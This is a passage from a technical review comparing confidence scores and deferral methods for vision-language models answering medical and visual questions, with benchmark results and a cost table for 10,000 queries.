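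Zhang trained a linear probe on each model's image encoder to check whether the blur was too weak. On 83 insensitive questions, these probes distinguished blurred from clear pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the most likely answer token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The encoders therefore represent the blur, but this doesn't show that they contain the information needed to answer correctly.

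VSI is most useful for confident errors, which Zhang defines as wrong answers whose output probability is above the median for that model and question set. A filter that accepts the half of answers with the highest output probability would let all of these errors through. On HallusionBench, which has many charts and diagrams, confident errors typically made up 25% to 30% of the answers in the lowest fifth by VSI.

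On POPE, a VSI below 0.05 flagged 42% of the answers. Confident errors were 2.1 times as common among these as among the 42% with the highest VSI. If the rate in the remaining 16% lies between those of the two groups, reviewing the flagged answers would catch roughly 54% to 60% of all confident errors. Reviewing a random 42% of answers would catch about 42% of them, so the flag adds roughly 12 to 18 percentage points, a small gain for the amount of review it requires.

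Output probability alone ranked answers best in 10 of 18 pairings of model and question set. VSI alone ranked them best in one, and combinations of scores that included VSI did so in seven. On MMVP, a set of questions about basic visual features, the relation between VSI and errors reversed for Qwen3-VL-8B, which got 15% of its least sensitive answers wrong and 25% of its most sensitive ones. The best AUROCs, 0.851 and 0.867, were for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on mathematics and science, but they come from 34 and 46 questions and are the highest of 36 results.

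The medical comparison gives another reason for caution about whether probes detect image use. Its first version claims that BICR gives lower confidence when a VLM answers without using the image. In the later version, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each of 5,000 medical images with three everyday photographs in turn and looked for answers that stayed the same every time. For the four VLMs with enough of these answers, no trained probe scored the unchanged answers significantly lower than the others. P(True) was 1.4 points lower for the unchanged answers, close to the 1.7-point difference in accuracy between the two groups.

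### An illustration with 10,000 queries

As an illustration, the table shows what each option would require for 10,000 queries to one VLM. It leaves out the marked answers that every option needs to set the threshold.

| Option | Marked answers for training | Extra work for 10,000 queries | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in the same reply | None | A few tokens per reply | Text |
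| Token probability | None | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | None | 10,000 one-token queries | Token probabilities |
| Eight sampled answers | None | 70,000 more answers | Text |
| BICR | 20,000, on everyday photographs | 10,000 runs of a small classifier | Hidden states |
| DualRead | SLAKE's training questions | 10,000 replays | Hidden states |
| VSI | None | 10,000 object searches and passes with a blurred image | Next-token probabilities |

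Training BICR also takes 20,000 passes with a black image, but these are needed only once. In practice, BICR and DualRead need a model whose weights the clinic can run itself.

People's time probably costs more than any of this computation. If an answer takes half a second to generate, the 70,000 extra answers take about 10 hours of computing. If a clinician needs one minute to mark an answer or handle a deferred case, marking 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours. The marking saves as much clinician time as it takes if it lets the system accept another 1,000 of the 10,000 queries.

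With Qwen3-VL-8B on radiology questions like SLAKE's, the old BICR probe could accept about 5,400 of the 10,000 answers after this marking, saving 90 hours. But a 20% error budget allows nearly 1,100 of those to be wrong, which may well be unacceptable. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the system couldn't accept any answers, so the marking would be useful only as a warning.

### Refitting, marking errors and weak models

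A clinic has to refit its probe and set a new threshold whenever it changes models. This work is manageable because the probe is small and the clinic can reuse its questions and reference answers if a program marks the new model's replies.

Any mistakes in marking the answers become part of the probe's training. In the medical comparison, GPT-5 mini did the marking. One of the researchers checked 200 free-form answers and agreed with 96.5% of the marks. Most of the disagreements were over right answers that GPT-5 mini had marked wrong, and errors of this kind make a threshold stricter than necessary. But the researcher wasn't a clinician, so the researcher and GPT-5 mini could have accepted the same medical mistake.

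No confidence score can make an inaccurate model reliable. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could detect collapsed lungs in 864 chest X-rays, half of which showed one. The model answered "no" every time, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Its confidence tended to be slightly lower on the X-rays with a collapsed lung (AUROC 0.586). A confidence threshold might therefore send some of those to a clinician, but any collapsed lung above the threshold would still be missed.

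Deferral can still help with a weak model if the score separates out a group of cases that the model gets right. With a perfect ranking, 49.4% of the pathology answers could be accepted at a 20% budget, so low accuracy explains only part of the failure there. On brain MRI, with a 10% budget, selecting cases by stated confidence produced a usefully large group for only one of the eight models that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested.

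Sinhal and colleagues only simulated the referral of doubtful tissue patches. No pathologist reviewed the patches, so the study can't show how many errors a specialist would have corrected or whether deferral reduces diagnostic errors in practice.
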